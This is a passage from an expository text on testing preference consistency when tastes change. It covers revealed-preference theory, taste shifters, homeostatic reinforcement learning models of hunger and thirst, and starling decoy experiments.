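The exception is when she bought the same amount of bread on two or more dates. Bread then adds the same amount to the cost of each bundle, whatever its virtual price, so a taste shifter cannot affect the comparison between them. Her purchases of other goods on those dates must therefore satisfy GARP among themselves. In practice, this matters most for goods people often do not buy at all.

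The proof adapts one in Varian's *Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods* (1988), which asks what an analyst can test when she knows how much of one good a consumer bought but not its price. If the quantity of that good differs in every observation, she can test nothing, because she can assume prices high enough that this good alone determines which bundle costs more. A taste shifter has the same effect, because the analyst knows the market price but not the virtual price.

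Varian also pointed out that the extra variable could be a characteristic that shifts tastes, such as household size or location, rather than a good, so the theorem also covers a state-dependent utility function u(x, z). If an analyst measures the shopper's hunger at every purchase, so finely that no two readings are the same, some function of groceries and hunger will rationalise any purchases she makes. Measuring the state helps only if states recur, because then all the purchases made at the same level of hunger must satisfy GARP.

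Even this test is unavailable if the analyst knows the omitted good's price but not its quantity. Varian's proof of that second result contained a mistake. In *A Comment on Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*, van Bruggen (2016) demonstrated the mistake with a three-purchase counterexample and gave a correct proof, so the result stands.

To make utility maximisation testable again, the analyst has to limit how much the missing factor can matter. Varian's illustration uses almost the same numbers as ours. A consumer buys (1, 2) for 5 when (2, 1) would have cost 4, and later does the reverse, but she also buys one unit of a third good on the first occasion and two on the second. Her choices are consistent only if the third good made the second bundle too expensive on the first occasion. If its price was then r, this requires 5 + r < 4 + 2r, so r must be more than 1. An analyst who knows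 that she spent less than 1 on the third good on the first occasion can therefore still reject utility maximisation. Similarly, if we know that our shopper's willingness to pay for bread cannot have fallen by more than 1, no taste shifter on bread that day can make her choices consistent.

Another option is to assume *separability*, meaning that the extra variable never affects how she ranks bundles of the observed goods. Hunger could then change how much she spends on groceries but not which basket she prefers at a given cost. Varian concluded that the usual consistency tests are really tests of this assumption.

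In *Revealed Price Preference*, Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2018) instead assume that the consumer weighs the utility of the goods the analyst sees against the disutility of spending money on them. If the basket she bought on Monday would have been cheaper at Tuesday's prices, then Tuesday's prices are better for her, and such comparisons must not form a cycle. Our shopper fails this test too, since each day's basket would have cost 8 instead of 10 at the other day's prices.

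### Finding the smallest change that fits

Since some change of taste nearly always fits, Adams and colleagues ask how small it could be. They look for utilities φ_t, positive values of money λ_t and taste shifters α_t that satisfy the Afriat inequalities with one added term:

φ_s ≤ φ_t + λ_t · p_t·(q_s − q_t) − α_t · (q_1s − q_1t) for every s and t.

A second condition, α_t ≤ λ_t · p_1t, prevents virtual prices from being negative. Setting α_1 = 0 makes tastes at the first date the standard of comparison, and fixing φ_1 and λ_1 gives utility a scale. The chosen solution is the one with the smallest sum of squared taste shifters. The constraints are linear and the quantity to minimise is a sum of squares, so this is a quadratic programme, which can be solved by standard methods.

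For the water and bread purchases, let φ_1 = 10 and λ_1 = 1. The inequalities reduce to α_2 ≤ −1 − λ_2. If money is worth the same to her on both days, the smallest change is α_2 = −2, as in the example above. But the answer depends on λ_2:

| Value of money on day 2 (λ_2) | Smallest taste shifter (α_2) | Virtual price of bread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.1 | 12 |
| 1 | −2 | 3 |
| 10 | −11 | 2.1 |

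The change that is smallest in utility is enormous in money, and vice versa. With only these two purchases, the programme would keep pushing λ_2 towards zero without reaching a minimum, unless the analyst set a lower bound on it. Adams and colleagues report their results in money, as α_t/λ_t, because α_t has no clear behavioural meaning, but the programme still minimises the taste shifters rather than the amounts of money.

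The smallest change can also be zero when tastes did change. In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei (2015) study people whose plans change over time but whose final purchases fit a single fixed utility function. Suppose Ben has 9 to spend over three days, the price is 1 each day, and on the first day his utility is log c_1 + log c_2 + log c_3. He spends 3 and plans to spend 3 on each of the other days. By the second day he is less patient, and his utility is 2 log c_2 + log c_3. He spends 4 and leaves 2. An analyst who sees only 3, 4 and 2 can rationalise them with 3 log c_1 + 4 log c_2 + 2 log c_3, and this function also correctly predicts his spending at any other prices. Selden and Wei show that the same thing happens with several more general forms of utility.

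### What British smokers' purchases revealed

Adams and colleagues applied their method to tobacco in the United Kingdom between 1980 and 2000. Tobacco became much more expensive relative to other goods over this period, and people learned more about its dangers, so a fall in smoking could be due to higher prices, changing tastes or both.

Their data came from the Family Expenditure Survey, which recorded the spending of about 7,000 households a year. They used every second year, partly to reduce the influence of habit, and followed people who were between 25 and 35 in 1980. They split this group into people who had left school by 15, the legal minimum at the time, and people who had stayed longer. They divided spending into tobacco and other nondurable goods.

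The survey drew new households each year, so the researchers could not follow individuals. Instead, they followed percentiles of tobacco spending within each education group, calling the 55th light smokers, the 65th moderate smokers and the 75th heavy smokers. This works only if changes in taste and price never alter how people within a group rank by tobacco spending, an assumption the researchers call "strong but not incredible".

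Rising incomes posed another problem because they keep budgets from crossing, which leaves little chance of observing a violation of GARP. Adams and colleagues therefore estimated what each group would have bought with a budget just large enough for the previous survey's bundle at the new prices. At these budgets, tobacco's share of spending fell from 3.6 to 0.6 per cent among more educated moderate smokers and from 8.3 to 6.7 per cent among less educated moderate smokers.

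They found that the price rise alone could not account for the fall in smoking in any of the six groups. Among light and moderate smokers, the more educated had moved further away from tobacco than the less educated, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals did not overlap. Among heavy smokers, education made no significant difference. For less educated heavy smokers, the estimated change was not significantly different from zero in some years.

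Knowledge of the risks followed a similar pattern. Between 1984 and 1996, the share of people who believed that smoking causes heart disease rose from 45 to 83 per cent in the more educated group and from 40 to 72 per cent in the less educated one. However, Adams and colleagues did not formally test whether this knowledge changed tastes, and the two groups' 1984 figures are hard to reconcile with the 26 per cent they report for the whole sample that year.

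The education result is weaker when they separate heavy drinkers from light drinkers. The difference is then significant only among moderate smokers who drink little, although they conclude that it holds for every group except heavy smokers who also drink heavily. All six groups share one base utility function, with the less educated heavy smokers of 1980 as the reference point, so the taste shifters measure lasting differences between groups as well as changes over time.

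The study attributed the change in tastes to tobacco on grounds outside the purchase data. Its own theorem implies that a changing taste for other goods could also have rationalised the same purchases. Its estimate of how far tastes for tobacco moved therefore assumes that those were the tastes that changed.

Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2005), in *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses*, had earlier applied similar shifts in marginal utility to three broad categories of spending in the same survey. They first checked whether sampling error could explain the violations, and considered taste change only where it could not. Tastes seemed stable for several years at a time, and the slow changes they found differed between richer and poorer households.

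### Choices from menus

A similar result holds when people pick from menus without prices. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, consider someone who chooses one item from every possible menu made from N alternatives. They let the analyst use several rankings and explain each choice by a ranking that places the chosen item first on its menu. They prove that N − 1 rankings are always enough.

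The proof is easy to follow with Ana's three fruits. She took the apple from the full bowl. We pick any fruit she did *not* take from the full bowl, say the banana, and put it second in two rankings:

- apple, banana, orange
- orange, banana, apple

If she takes the apple from any menu, the first ranking explains it, and if she takes the orange, the second does. If she takes the banana, either the apple or the orange must have been missing from the menu, because she didn't take the banana from the full bowl. The ranking that puts the missing fruit first then makes the banana the best one available. There are 24 possible patterns of choice over menus of two or three fruits. Only 6 fit a single ranking, but each of the 24 fits some pair of rankings.

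This assumes that she always makes the same choice from the same menu. If her choice from the full bowl varies with her internal state, N rankings, each with a different fruit on top, are enough to explain her choices.

An explanation that uses few rankings can still be informative. Kalai and colleagues also show that as N grows, the proportion of choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks to zero. If two rankings explain someone's choices among fifty dishes, this is very unlikely to be an accident. Their example, from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, is a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. The diner takes frog's legs as a sign that the cook is skilled enough to be trusted with a steak. One ranking applies when frog's legs are on the menu and the other when they aren't. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge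 that this explanation is appealing largely because a simple rule determines which ranking applies, which their count of rankings ignores. An analyst who attributes one ranking to a person when hungry and another when full also needs a simple rule for when each applies.

Mistakes inflate the number of rankings needed to explain a set of choices, because each mistake may need its own ranking. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, proposes penalising each additional ranking and each unexplained choice. In a version of the frog's legs example with ten main dishes and diners who sometimes err, one ranking explains about 47 per cent of choices and two explain 93 per cent. A third adds only about 3 percentage points, which suggests two real preferences and some noise. Explaining every choice takes six rankings. Liang proves that a suitable penalty recovers the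 right number of preferences with high probability, if the preferences differ enough and errors are rare enough. Identifying the preferences is harder than finding their number, because most sets of several rankings explain exactly the same choices as some other set. Under certain conditions, recording the context of each choice resolves this ambiguity.

### Can we keep tastes fixed after all?

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed treating tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone. They expected to find the real causes of behaviour in prices and incomes, and thought that economists who explain behaviour by a change in taste stop looking for those causes.

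In their model, people use goods, time and skill to produce what they really want, such as nourishment or the enjoyment of music, and they get utility from these rather than directly from what they buy. Each has a *shadow price*, the cost to the person of producing one more unit. Suppose a listener values an hour of her time at 10, and an hour of music gives her one unit of enjoyment when she is a novice but two after a year of practice. The shadow price falls from 10 to 5, so she enjoys more music than before, though her taste for it is the same. Stigler and Becker add that part of the early listening is an investment, because it makes later listening more rewarding.

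They explain heroin addiction by the same mechanism in reverse. The user wants euphoria, and past use makes it harder to produce. If a dose first yields one unit of euphoria and later only half a unit, a user who cuts back from 10 units of euphoria to 8 needs 16 doses instead of 10, so he uses more heroin even though he gets less euphoria. This happens only if his demand for euphoria responds little to its shadow price. Otherwise he would cut back on euphoria enough to use less heroin as well.

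Shadow prices resemble the virtual prices of Adams and colleagues and raise the same difficulty. If the analyst can assign any skill or "consumption capital" to a person at any date, she can produce any shadow price she needs, and Varian's theorem applies again. To avoid explaining everything, Stigler and Becker must specify in measurable terms how this capital grows and affects production. They partly do this by making it depend on past consumption and education. They also use their model to predict that demand for beneficially addictive activities like music will respond strongly to price, and demand for harmfully addictive ones weakly. They accept that their general thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. Bodily needs could also constrain such a model, if the analyst knows how eating and fasting change them.

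### Can we redescribe what she chose?

The other way to keep preferences fixed is to describe the alternatives more finely. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without considering something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. One of his examples closely resembles the polite guest who leaves the last apple. Her preference seems to change with the number of apples in the basket, but there is no inconsistency if "the last apple" is treated as a separate alternative.

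A person who always takes the second-largest slice of cake so as not to look greedy has one simple motive. But if the analyst knows only the sizes of the slices, explaining choices among eight of them takes three rankings, and the number of rankings grows with the logarithm of the number of slices. Kalai and colleagues agree that an analyst who knows about such a motive should redescribe the alternatives to reflect it, even if a few rankings could explain the choices without this change.

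But the analyst can make any choices consistent this way, for instance by counting bread on the first day and bread on the second as different goods. The philosopher John Broome used this to argue against the view that any preferences are rationally acceptable so long as they are coherent. If an agent may distinguish outcomes however she likes, transitivity forbids nothing, because she can always describe a cycle as a ranking of more finely divided outcomes. Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This would let us distinguish the last apple from one of several, but not an apple on Monday from an identical one on Tuesday, unless something else about them differs. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses the same danger that redescribing outcomes will leave the rules of rationality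 forbidding nothing.

Broome's rule requires a prior judgement about which preferences are reasonable, so anyone who uses it cannot infer preferences from choices alone. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends the view Broome attacked, on the ground that standard decision theory already assumes that the description of a decision problem includes everything relevant. This suggests that an analyst should settle on the description before looking at the choices. The description must also be coarse enough for the same alternatives to come up again.

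Suppose the analyst decides in advance that only the weather may affect how the shopper ranks water and bread. If the first day was cold and the second hot, the two purchases no longer conflict. But if the third day is cold and the shopper buys (4, 2) at prices 2 and 1, as on the second day, then the purchases on the two cold days violate GARP, and a difference in weather cannot explain the violation.

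## How can fixed bodily needs produce changing preferences?

A theory that lets tastes change freely can explain any behaviour, so a useful theory has to specify how they change. For food, drink, salt and warmth, physiology suggests a rule. The body keeps certain variables, such as its temperature and the salt in its blood, close to particular levels, and an animal values whatever brings them back to those levels. Its preferences depend on how far its body currently is from each level, so they can change even when the levels stay the same.

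### From need to reward

The psychologist Clark Hull built a theory of motivation on this idea in the 1940s. In his theory, a *need* is a departure of the body from its best condition. It produces a drive, and animals learn to repeat whatever reduces it. Hull's theory dominated the psychology of motivation for about two decades, but critics found behaviour it could not explain. For example, animals often eat before they are short of food, and people work for money, which by itself relieves no bodily need.

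Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave Hull's idea a mathematical form and combined it with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Their model has four parts:

1. The *internal state* H = (h_1, …, h_N) lists the current levels of the regulated variables, such as water, glucose and temperature.
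2. The *set point* H\* = (h\*_1, …, h\*_N) lists the levels to which the body returns them.
3. The *drive* D(H) measures how far the internal state is from the set point.
4. An outcome K, such as a drink, moves the internal state from H to H + K. Its *reward* is the resulting fall in drive, r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K).

An outcome that moves the state further from the set point has a negative reward. Keramati and Gutkin argue that this definition avoids the familiar circularity of psychologists claiming that animals seek reward and then defining reward as whatever animals seek. In their model, reward depends on physiological quantities that a researcher can measure without observing choices.

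The general formula for the drive is

D(H) = (Σ_i |h\*_i − h_i|^n)^(1/m).

The exponent n controls how quickly a deviation becomes urgent as it grows, and m rescales the total. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), a review of work on the model, states that with m = n = 2 the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance to the set point. The 2014 paper mistakenly gives m = n = 1 for this case, but those values make the drive the sum of the deviations. The example below uses n = 2 and m = 1, so the drive is the sum of the squared deviations.

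### A thirsty animal changes its mind

Suppose an animal is 6 units short of water and 2 units short of food. Its drive is 6² + 2² = 40. It can take 2 units of water or 2 of food. The water would reduce the drive to 4² + 2² = 20, for a reward of 20. The food would reduce it to 6² + 0² = 36, for a reward of 4. The animal drinks, and then faces the same choice again.

| | Water deficit | Food deficit | Drive | Reward for two units of water | Reward for two units of food |
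|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 2 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| After one drink | 4 | 2 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| After two drinks | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| After three drinks | 0 | 2 | 4 | −4 | 4 |

After two drinks the animal is indifferent. If it drinks a third time, it reaches its set point for water. A fourth drink would overshoot by two units and increase the drive by 4. The animal now prefers food, although neither the drive function nor the set point has changed.

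In general, k units of something the animal lacks by d units bring a reward of

d² − (d − k)² = 2dk − k².

The first term is the size of the portion multiplied by twice the deficit. Several earlier models used only a term of this kind, so in them a larger portion is always more rewarding to a hungry animal. The second term makes the reward rise and then fall as the portion grows. For an animal 3 units short, a portion of 3 gives a reward of 9, a portion of 6 gives 0, and a portion of 8 gives −16. Keramati and Gutkin propose using this difference to test their model against the earlier ones. The test works only if the animal has to consume the whole portion, because otherwise it could stop at 3 units.

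### What choices identify when the state is known

At any moment, D(H) is the same for every alternative, so it cannot affect which one the animal takes. The animal takes K over K′ when D(H + K) is lower than D(H + K′). An analyst who knows H can therefore treat each choice as a comparison between two internal states that the animal could have reached. The negative of the drive, −D, is an ordinal utility function over these states, and the state-dependent utility of an outcome is u(K, H) = −D(H + K).

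This is much more restrictive than a table like the diner's, which has a separate column of utilities for each state, because choices made at different levels of hunger or thirst can contradict each other. When our animal first chose water, it showed that it preferred deficits of 4 and 2 to deficits of 6 and 0. Suppose that on another day it is 8 units short of water and 2 short of food, and can have either four units of water or two of each. The first option again leads to deficits of 4 and 2, and the second to deficits of 6 and 0. If the animal takes the second, no drive function with a fixed set point can rationalise both choices unless it assigns both outcomes the same drive.

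With m = 2 instead of 1, the rewards at the start would be about 1.85 and 0.32 rather than 20 and 4, but water would still come first. Since −D is only an ordinal utility, choices between outcomes known with certainty carry no information about m.

They also cannot show whether thirst makes food less valuable. In the table, food is worth 4 however thirsty the animal is. Keramati and Gutkin prefer exponents with n > m > 1, which make one need reduce the reward for satisfying another. They cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, for example. With n = 4 and m = 3, removing a food deficit of 2 is worth about 2.5 to an animal that is not thirsty, but only about 0.04 to one with a water deficit of 6. The thirsty animal would still take the food if the alternative was nothing. The lower value changes that choice only if getting the food has a drawback that the drive does not include,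 such as effort. If the effort of walking to the food subtracted 1 from its value, the animal would go when it was not thirsty and stay put when it was.

Gambles can provide the missing information, as they did for Ana's fruit. Suppose an animal lacks four units of water and nothing else. If its drive is the squared deficit, two units for certain give a reward of 12, while an even chance of four units or none gives 8 on average, so it prefers the certain drink. If its drive is straight-line distance, both options give 2 on average and it is indifferent. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that regulating the body makes animals averse to risk, because one large deviation is worse than several small ones. This risk aversion follows from their choice of exponents, and the straight-line version of the same model lacks it.

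Animals choose what to consume before they have digested it. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment by David McFarland in which thirsty animals learned to use a key that delivered water to the mouth, but other animals never learned to use a key that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain calculates reward from an estimate of K based on taste and smell. If so, an animal's choices show how it ranks the states it *expects* to reach. A rat that drinks saccharin solution may want calories and misjudge how many it is getting, so an analyst who used the true K would wrongly conclude that it wanted something else.

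### A moved state or a moved set point?

If the analyst doesn't know H, they can't identify H\* from choices, because the drive depends on the internal state only through the difference H\* − H. Adding the same amount to H and H\* leaves this difference, and therefore every reward and choice, unchanged.

An animal with a water level of 44 and a set point of 50 behaves the same as one with a level of 54 and a set point of 60. Both are 6 units short, and a drink that adds 2 units leaves both 4 short. If an animal's deficit grows from 6 to 9 overnight, it may have lost 3 units of water, or its set point may have risen by 3. Similarly, a person who reaches for a blanket may have got cold or may be starting a fever. The choice of the blanket fits both explanations, though a thermometer could help distinguish them.

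Taste adds a third explanation. Keramati and Gutkin model very palatable food by adding a bonus T to its reward that does not depend on the animal's needs. They show that with squared deficits and a portion of size K, this bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), or as making the animal underestimate its internal state by that amount. Suppose we flavour the water in our example so that each two-unit drink brings a bonus of 4. At a water deficit of d, the reward rises from 4d − 4 to 4d. An unflavoured drink would bring the same reward if the set point were one unit higher, or if the animal felt one unit drier than it was.

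The analyst can also use the formula to separate taste from the other two explanations by changing the portion size. If the taste bonus is the same for small and large portions, halving the portion doubles the apparent shift in the set point, whereas a real shift would stay the same. The analyst can also offer plain water, since a liking for the flavour should not affect that choice. Neither test can distinguish a raised set point from an underestimated state.

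Even a blood test may not answer this last question, because it measures the body's actual state, but the animal acts on what its brain registers. *Homeostasis after injury* models an agent that has to infer its own internal state from noisy signals alone. If such an agent drinks too much, it may have a high set point or a mistaken belief about how much water it has.

Some assumptions about how the internal state changes between choices let an analyst infer the set point. If the body loses a fixed amount of water each hour, shifting H and H\* together still has no effect on behaviour. If it loses a fixed *percentage*, an animal has to drink twice as much to maintain a level of 200 as to maintain a level of 100. An analyst who knows the percentage can then work out the level from long-run intake. This estimate depends on the assumed physiology as well as the choices, so a wrong percentage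 would give a wrong set point.

### Salt, dopamine and a single number

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) fits the model to data from sodium-depleted rats. Rats normally avoid strong salt solutions but drink them eagerly when short of sodium. The behavioural data came from an experiment in which sodium-depleted rats had ten minutes with two bottles, one containing sodium chloride and the other potassium chloride. Only about a tenth of what they drank came from the potassium bottle.

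Duriez and colleagues adjusted six parameters until their simulated rats matched that one figure. The parameters were the set point, the learning rate, the randomness of choice, the sodium gained from each drink, the sodium lost between drinks and the effort of drinking. Many combinations of six parameters can produce the same number, so the researchers estimated a range of plausible values for each parameter. Their simulated body loses a constant amount of sodium between choices, so the equivalence between moving the state and moving the set point holds exactly. The data therefore provide information only about the starting deficit, and the researchers had to choose a starting sodium level to convert that deficit into a set point.

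They then compared the simulations with recordings of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Many neuroscientists think brief bursts of dopamine signal a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. When researchers put ten small doses of sodium solution into the mouths of sodium-depleted rats, the first five caused larger bursts than the last five. The simulated prediction errors declined similarly, and their remaining differences from the recordings were not statistically significant.

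This is encouraging, because the researchers did not use the dopamine data to set the parameters. But the comparison is not very demanding. Each group had only five or six rats, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. Duriez and colleagues also scaled both sets of results so that the first five responses matched, which left only the size of the decline to test.

The study also included lithium chloride, which tastes like sodium chloride to rats but does not restore their sodium. Inexperienced depleted rats like the two equally. The simulated rats do too, because Duriez and colleagues gave both solutions the same initial estimate of K. The simulation's more informative prediction is that rats that can drink only lithium chloride gradually learn that it does not help and mostly stop drinking it. If real rats did the same, their preference would have changed through learning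 while their need for sodium remained.

Duriez and colleagues say that measuring the properties of the drive function from behaviour remains a key open challenge. They add that even when brain activity tracks an animal's needs, it is unclear whether the activity represents the internal state or the drive.

### What an animal eats in the long run

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model could reproduce the diets that biologists observe over longer periods. They simulated four-legged animals that had to learn to walk and to collect red and blue balls of food, with a different nutrient in each color. The drive was the sum of squared deviations for the two nutrients, as in our example, and the reward also included small penalties for effort and bad posture.

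After training, the researchers gave the animals food containing both nutrients in a fixed ratio. If the ratio doesn't match its needs, an animal has to compromise. Biologists have described three patterns of compromise, all of which appear in locusts. Suppose an animal needs 6 units of blue nutrient and 2 of red, and each portion of the only available food contains 1 unit of blue and 2 of red.

| Pattern | Portions eaten | Blue nutrient | Red nutrient |
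|---|---|---|---|
| *Closest distance*: get as near as possible to the target | 2 | 4 short | 2 over |
| *Equal distance*: make the shortage equal the excess | 2⅔ | 3⅓ short | 3⅓ over |
| *No interaction*: meet the need for one nutrient and ignore the other | 6 | Exact | 10 over |

The first pattern minimises the sum of squares, 4² + 2² = 20. The simulated animals produced all three patterns when the researchers varied the animals' metabolism but kept the same reward function. Animals that lost both nutrients at a steady rate showed the closest-distance pattern. Those whose bodies could use an excess of one nutrient to make up for a shortage of the other showed the equal-distance pattern. Animals that immediately discarded any excess red nutrient, and never ran short of it, ignored red altogether.

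But the researchers could also move animals with the first kind of metabolism towards the no-interaction pattern by giving blue up to sixteen times as much weight as red in the drive. So if an animal overeats red nutrient, we can't tell from its total intake whether its body disposes of the excess harmlessly or its drive puts little weight on red. The difference matters for inferring the animal's needs, because in the second case the excess builds up in its body.

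Yoshida and colleagues used hypothetical nutrients and compared the simulations with the general shapes of the three patterns rather than fitting them to the intake of particular animals. They also left out simulated animals that died before the end of the test. The results show that a fixed drive can generate these patterns, but not that locusts have such a drive.

### Appetite in depression

Some people with depression lose their appetite and others eat more. Uchida, Hikida and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression*, used simulations to explore whether changes in *interoception*, the sensing of one's own internal state, could explain both. They multiplied the gap between the internal state and the set point by a factor η. The agent underestimates its deficit when η is below 1 and overestimates it when η is above 1.

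In the first task, a food-deprived agent repeatedly chose between eating and doing nothing. Its nutritional level started at 100 and its set point was 200, both assumed values. With a low η, the agent got less reward from each meal, ate less often and spent more time far from its set point. A high η had the opposite effects. Uchida and colleagues compare these results with brain scans of depressed patients, which showed lower activity in reward areas in those who had lost their appetite and higher activity in those whose appetite had grown. They did not fit the model to any patient's choices.

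They then changed two other parameters that psychiatrists have linked to depression: β, which controls how consistently the agent takes the action it values most, and γ, the weight it gives to future rewards. In the first task, lowering η, β or γ similarly made the agent worse at regulating its nutrition. In a second task, the agent could eat a small meal at the foot of a mountain or use energy climbing to a large meal at the top. Agents with a low β or γ reached the top less efficiently, while those with a low η performed about as well as the healthy agent. The paper is inconsistent about high η. According to its results, these agents reached the summit faster, but according to its discussion, they had difficulty reaching it.

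Uchida and colleagues conclude that people who behave alike in one task may do so for different reasons, and that a second task may separate them. This is plausible for η and γ, but not for η and β. In their model, η multiplies every reward by the same factor. The agent learns the values of its actions from these rewards, starting from zero, so the values change by that factor too. The probability of each choice depends only on β times these values, so a suitable change in β affects choices in exactly the same way as a change in η. The difference between low η and low β in the mountain task must therefore come from how far the researchers lowered each one, or from chance. Choices in more tasks of this kind would not separate η from β, but a measure of reward in the brain might, because only η changes the size of the rewards.

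### Acting before the need arises

One of the main objections to Hull's theory was that animals prepare for needs they do not yet have. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which rats received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, and on the first day the rats' temperature fell significantly. Over eight days the fall gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in advance, although doing so moved them away from the set point.

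Keramati and Gutkin answer the objection by supposing that animals maximise the sum of present and future rewards, with each later period counting γ times as much as the one before. If D_0 is the current drive, D_1 the drive one period later, and so on, the sum is

(D_0 − D_1) + γ(D_1 − D_2) + γ²(D_2 − D_3) + … = D_0 − (1 − γ)(D_1 + γD_2 + γ²D_3 + …).

Because the animal can't change D_0, when γ is below 1 it gets the most reward by minimizing the discounted total of its future deviations. Suppose a cue means that an animal's temperature is about to fall by 4 units. If the animal does nothing, its squared deviation is 0 now and 16 in the next period. If it first warms up by 2 units, its squared deviation is 4 in both periods. Warming up is better when 4 + 4γ is less than 16γ, or when γ is more than a third.

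If γ equals 1, the last term disappears, so all routes that end at the set point bring the same total reward, even one that nearly kills the animal. Keramati and Gutkin take this as a reason why animals should discount the future. But the result depends on defining reward as the fall in drive. An agent that minimised its total deviation from the set point over a given period could avoid dangerous routes without discounting.

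This solution makes identification harder. An observer who does not know about the cue sees an animal at its normal temperature choosing to get warmer, and may conclude that its set point has risen. Some physiologists explain anticipation that way, in a theory called *allostasis*, which holds that the body adjusts its set points to meet expected demands. Keramati and Gutkin think an experiment could distinguish this theory from their own. On their reading, allostasis allows only reflexes such as shivering, whereas their model predicts that an animal could also learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold.

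Fever shows how hard it can be to tell whether a set point has changed, even when we can measure the internal state. Doctors usually describe a fever as a raised set point. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues instead describes it as a temporary rise above the set point, which the body tolerates because it helps bring immune signals back to normal. Both descriptions fit a patient who has a high temperature and asks for another blanket.

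Other researchers doubt that a body needs set points. In *settling point* theories, weight or temperature is stable because opposing processes balance, as the water level in a leaking bath settles where inflow equals outflow. Keramati and Gutkin reply that we can describe such a system by an energy function with its minimum at the settling point, and use that function as the drive. This makes the set point an "as if" description, like Samuelson's ball rolling down the plane. It predicts choices as long as the balance lasts, but if either process changes, so does the apparent set point.

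### Wants that have no set point

Keramati and Gutkin accept that their theory covers only rewards with a corresponding regulatory system. They call explaining social rewards and the appeal of novelty a key challenge for future work. Reproduction is also a problem for the theory, since parents sometimes sacrifice their own bodily stability for their offspring.

Some proposals extend the model beyond bodily needs. Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, cited in the 2025 review, suggest that people set themselves financial goals, which then act as set points for money. The review also mentions recent evidence that brain circuits regulate social contact in a similar way to food and water. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* divides an agent's essential variables into physical and social ones, and defines a need in either group as a deviation from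 a set point.

For social contact, the proposal may become testable if researchers find a signal in the brain that tracks how much company an animal has had. It is harder to test for money. Suppose a worker turns down overtime in March and accepts it in April. An analyst can say that the worker had reached her target in March and fell short of it in April, or that she raised the target in between. If the analyst is free to choose the target each month, the proposal can explain any pattern of work, just as unmeasured "consumption capital" can in Stigler and Becker's theory. To test the explanation, the analyst has to learn the target from something other than the overtime, such as a budget the worker wrote in February.

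## What happens to measured preferences when hunger and thirst are manipulated?

An analyst cannot tell from choices alone whether an animal's deficit or its set point has changed. But an experimenter can control the deficit, for example by feeding the same bird more in one week than in the next, and compare its choices. Such experiments suggest that differences in hunger can make a consistent animal look inconsistent. They also raise the question of whether a choice depends on how hungry the animal is when it chooses or on how hungry it was when it learned what the options were worth.

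### Two good options and a decoy

Schuck-Paim and colleagues, whose example of the diner appeared earlier, ran their experiments on European starlings in cages with three coloured keys. A bird pecked a key, waited, and pecked again for its food, and the keys then stayed dark for a minute. The colour of a key showed which of four options it offered:

| Option | Food | Delay | Food per second of delay | Food per minute, including the pause |
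|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 units | 10 s | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick | 2 units | 4 s | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 units | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 unit | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The ratio of food to delay predicts starlings' preferences well, so the researchers made it equal for the large option and the quick option, and half as high for the two decoys.

If a bird's ranking depends only on the options themselves, adding a worse third option should not affect how it divides its choices between the other two. People often violate this principle, called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Some theories explain the violations by supposing that people compare options one feature at a time. They predict that the slow decoy will make the large option more attractive, because the large option brings the same amount of food sooner, while the quick option brings less food than the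 decoy. By the same logic, the small decoy should make the quick option more attractive.

But the slow decoy also gives four times as much food per minute as the small one, so a bird that trains with it will be less hungry. The researchers tested the birds under three conditions to separate the effect of hunger from that of comparison. In each condition, every bird went through a high-intake and a low-intake treatment of 20 sessions.

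In the first condition, ten birds chose between the large and quick options and never saw a decoy. The researchers gave them as much free food as one decoy or the other would have supplied on a quarter of feeding opportunities. In the second, six birds trained with the slow decoy in one treatment and the small decoy in the other, and ate whatever they earned. In the third, six other birds trained the same way, but the researchers topped up their food to make intake equal in both treatments.

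The results below are for choices between the large and quick options alone, over the last five sessions of each treatment.

| Condition | Birds | Did intake differ between treatments? | Was preference for the large option stronger in the low-intake treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free food, no decoys | 10 | Yes | Yes (p < 0.008) |
| Decoys, intake left to differ | 6 | Yes | Apparently (p = 0.06) |
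| Decoys, intake equalised | 6 | No | No detectable difference (p = 0.677) |

A difference in food intake alone shifted preferences when no decoy was present. When the decoys were present and intake differed, preference for the large option was stronger with the small decoy. This is the result expected from hunger, whereas the comparison theories predict the opposite.

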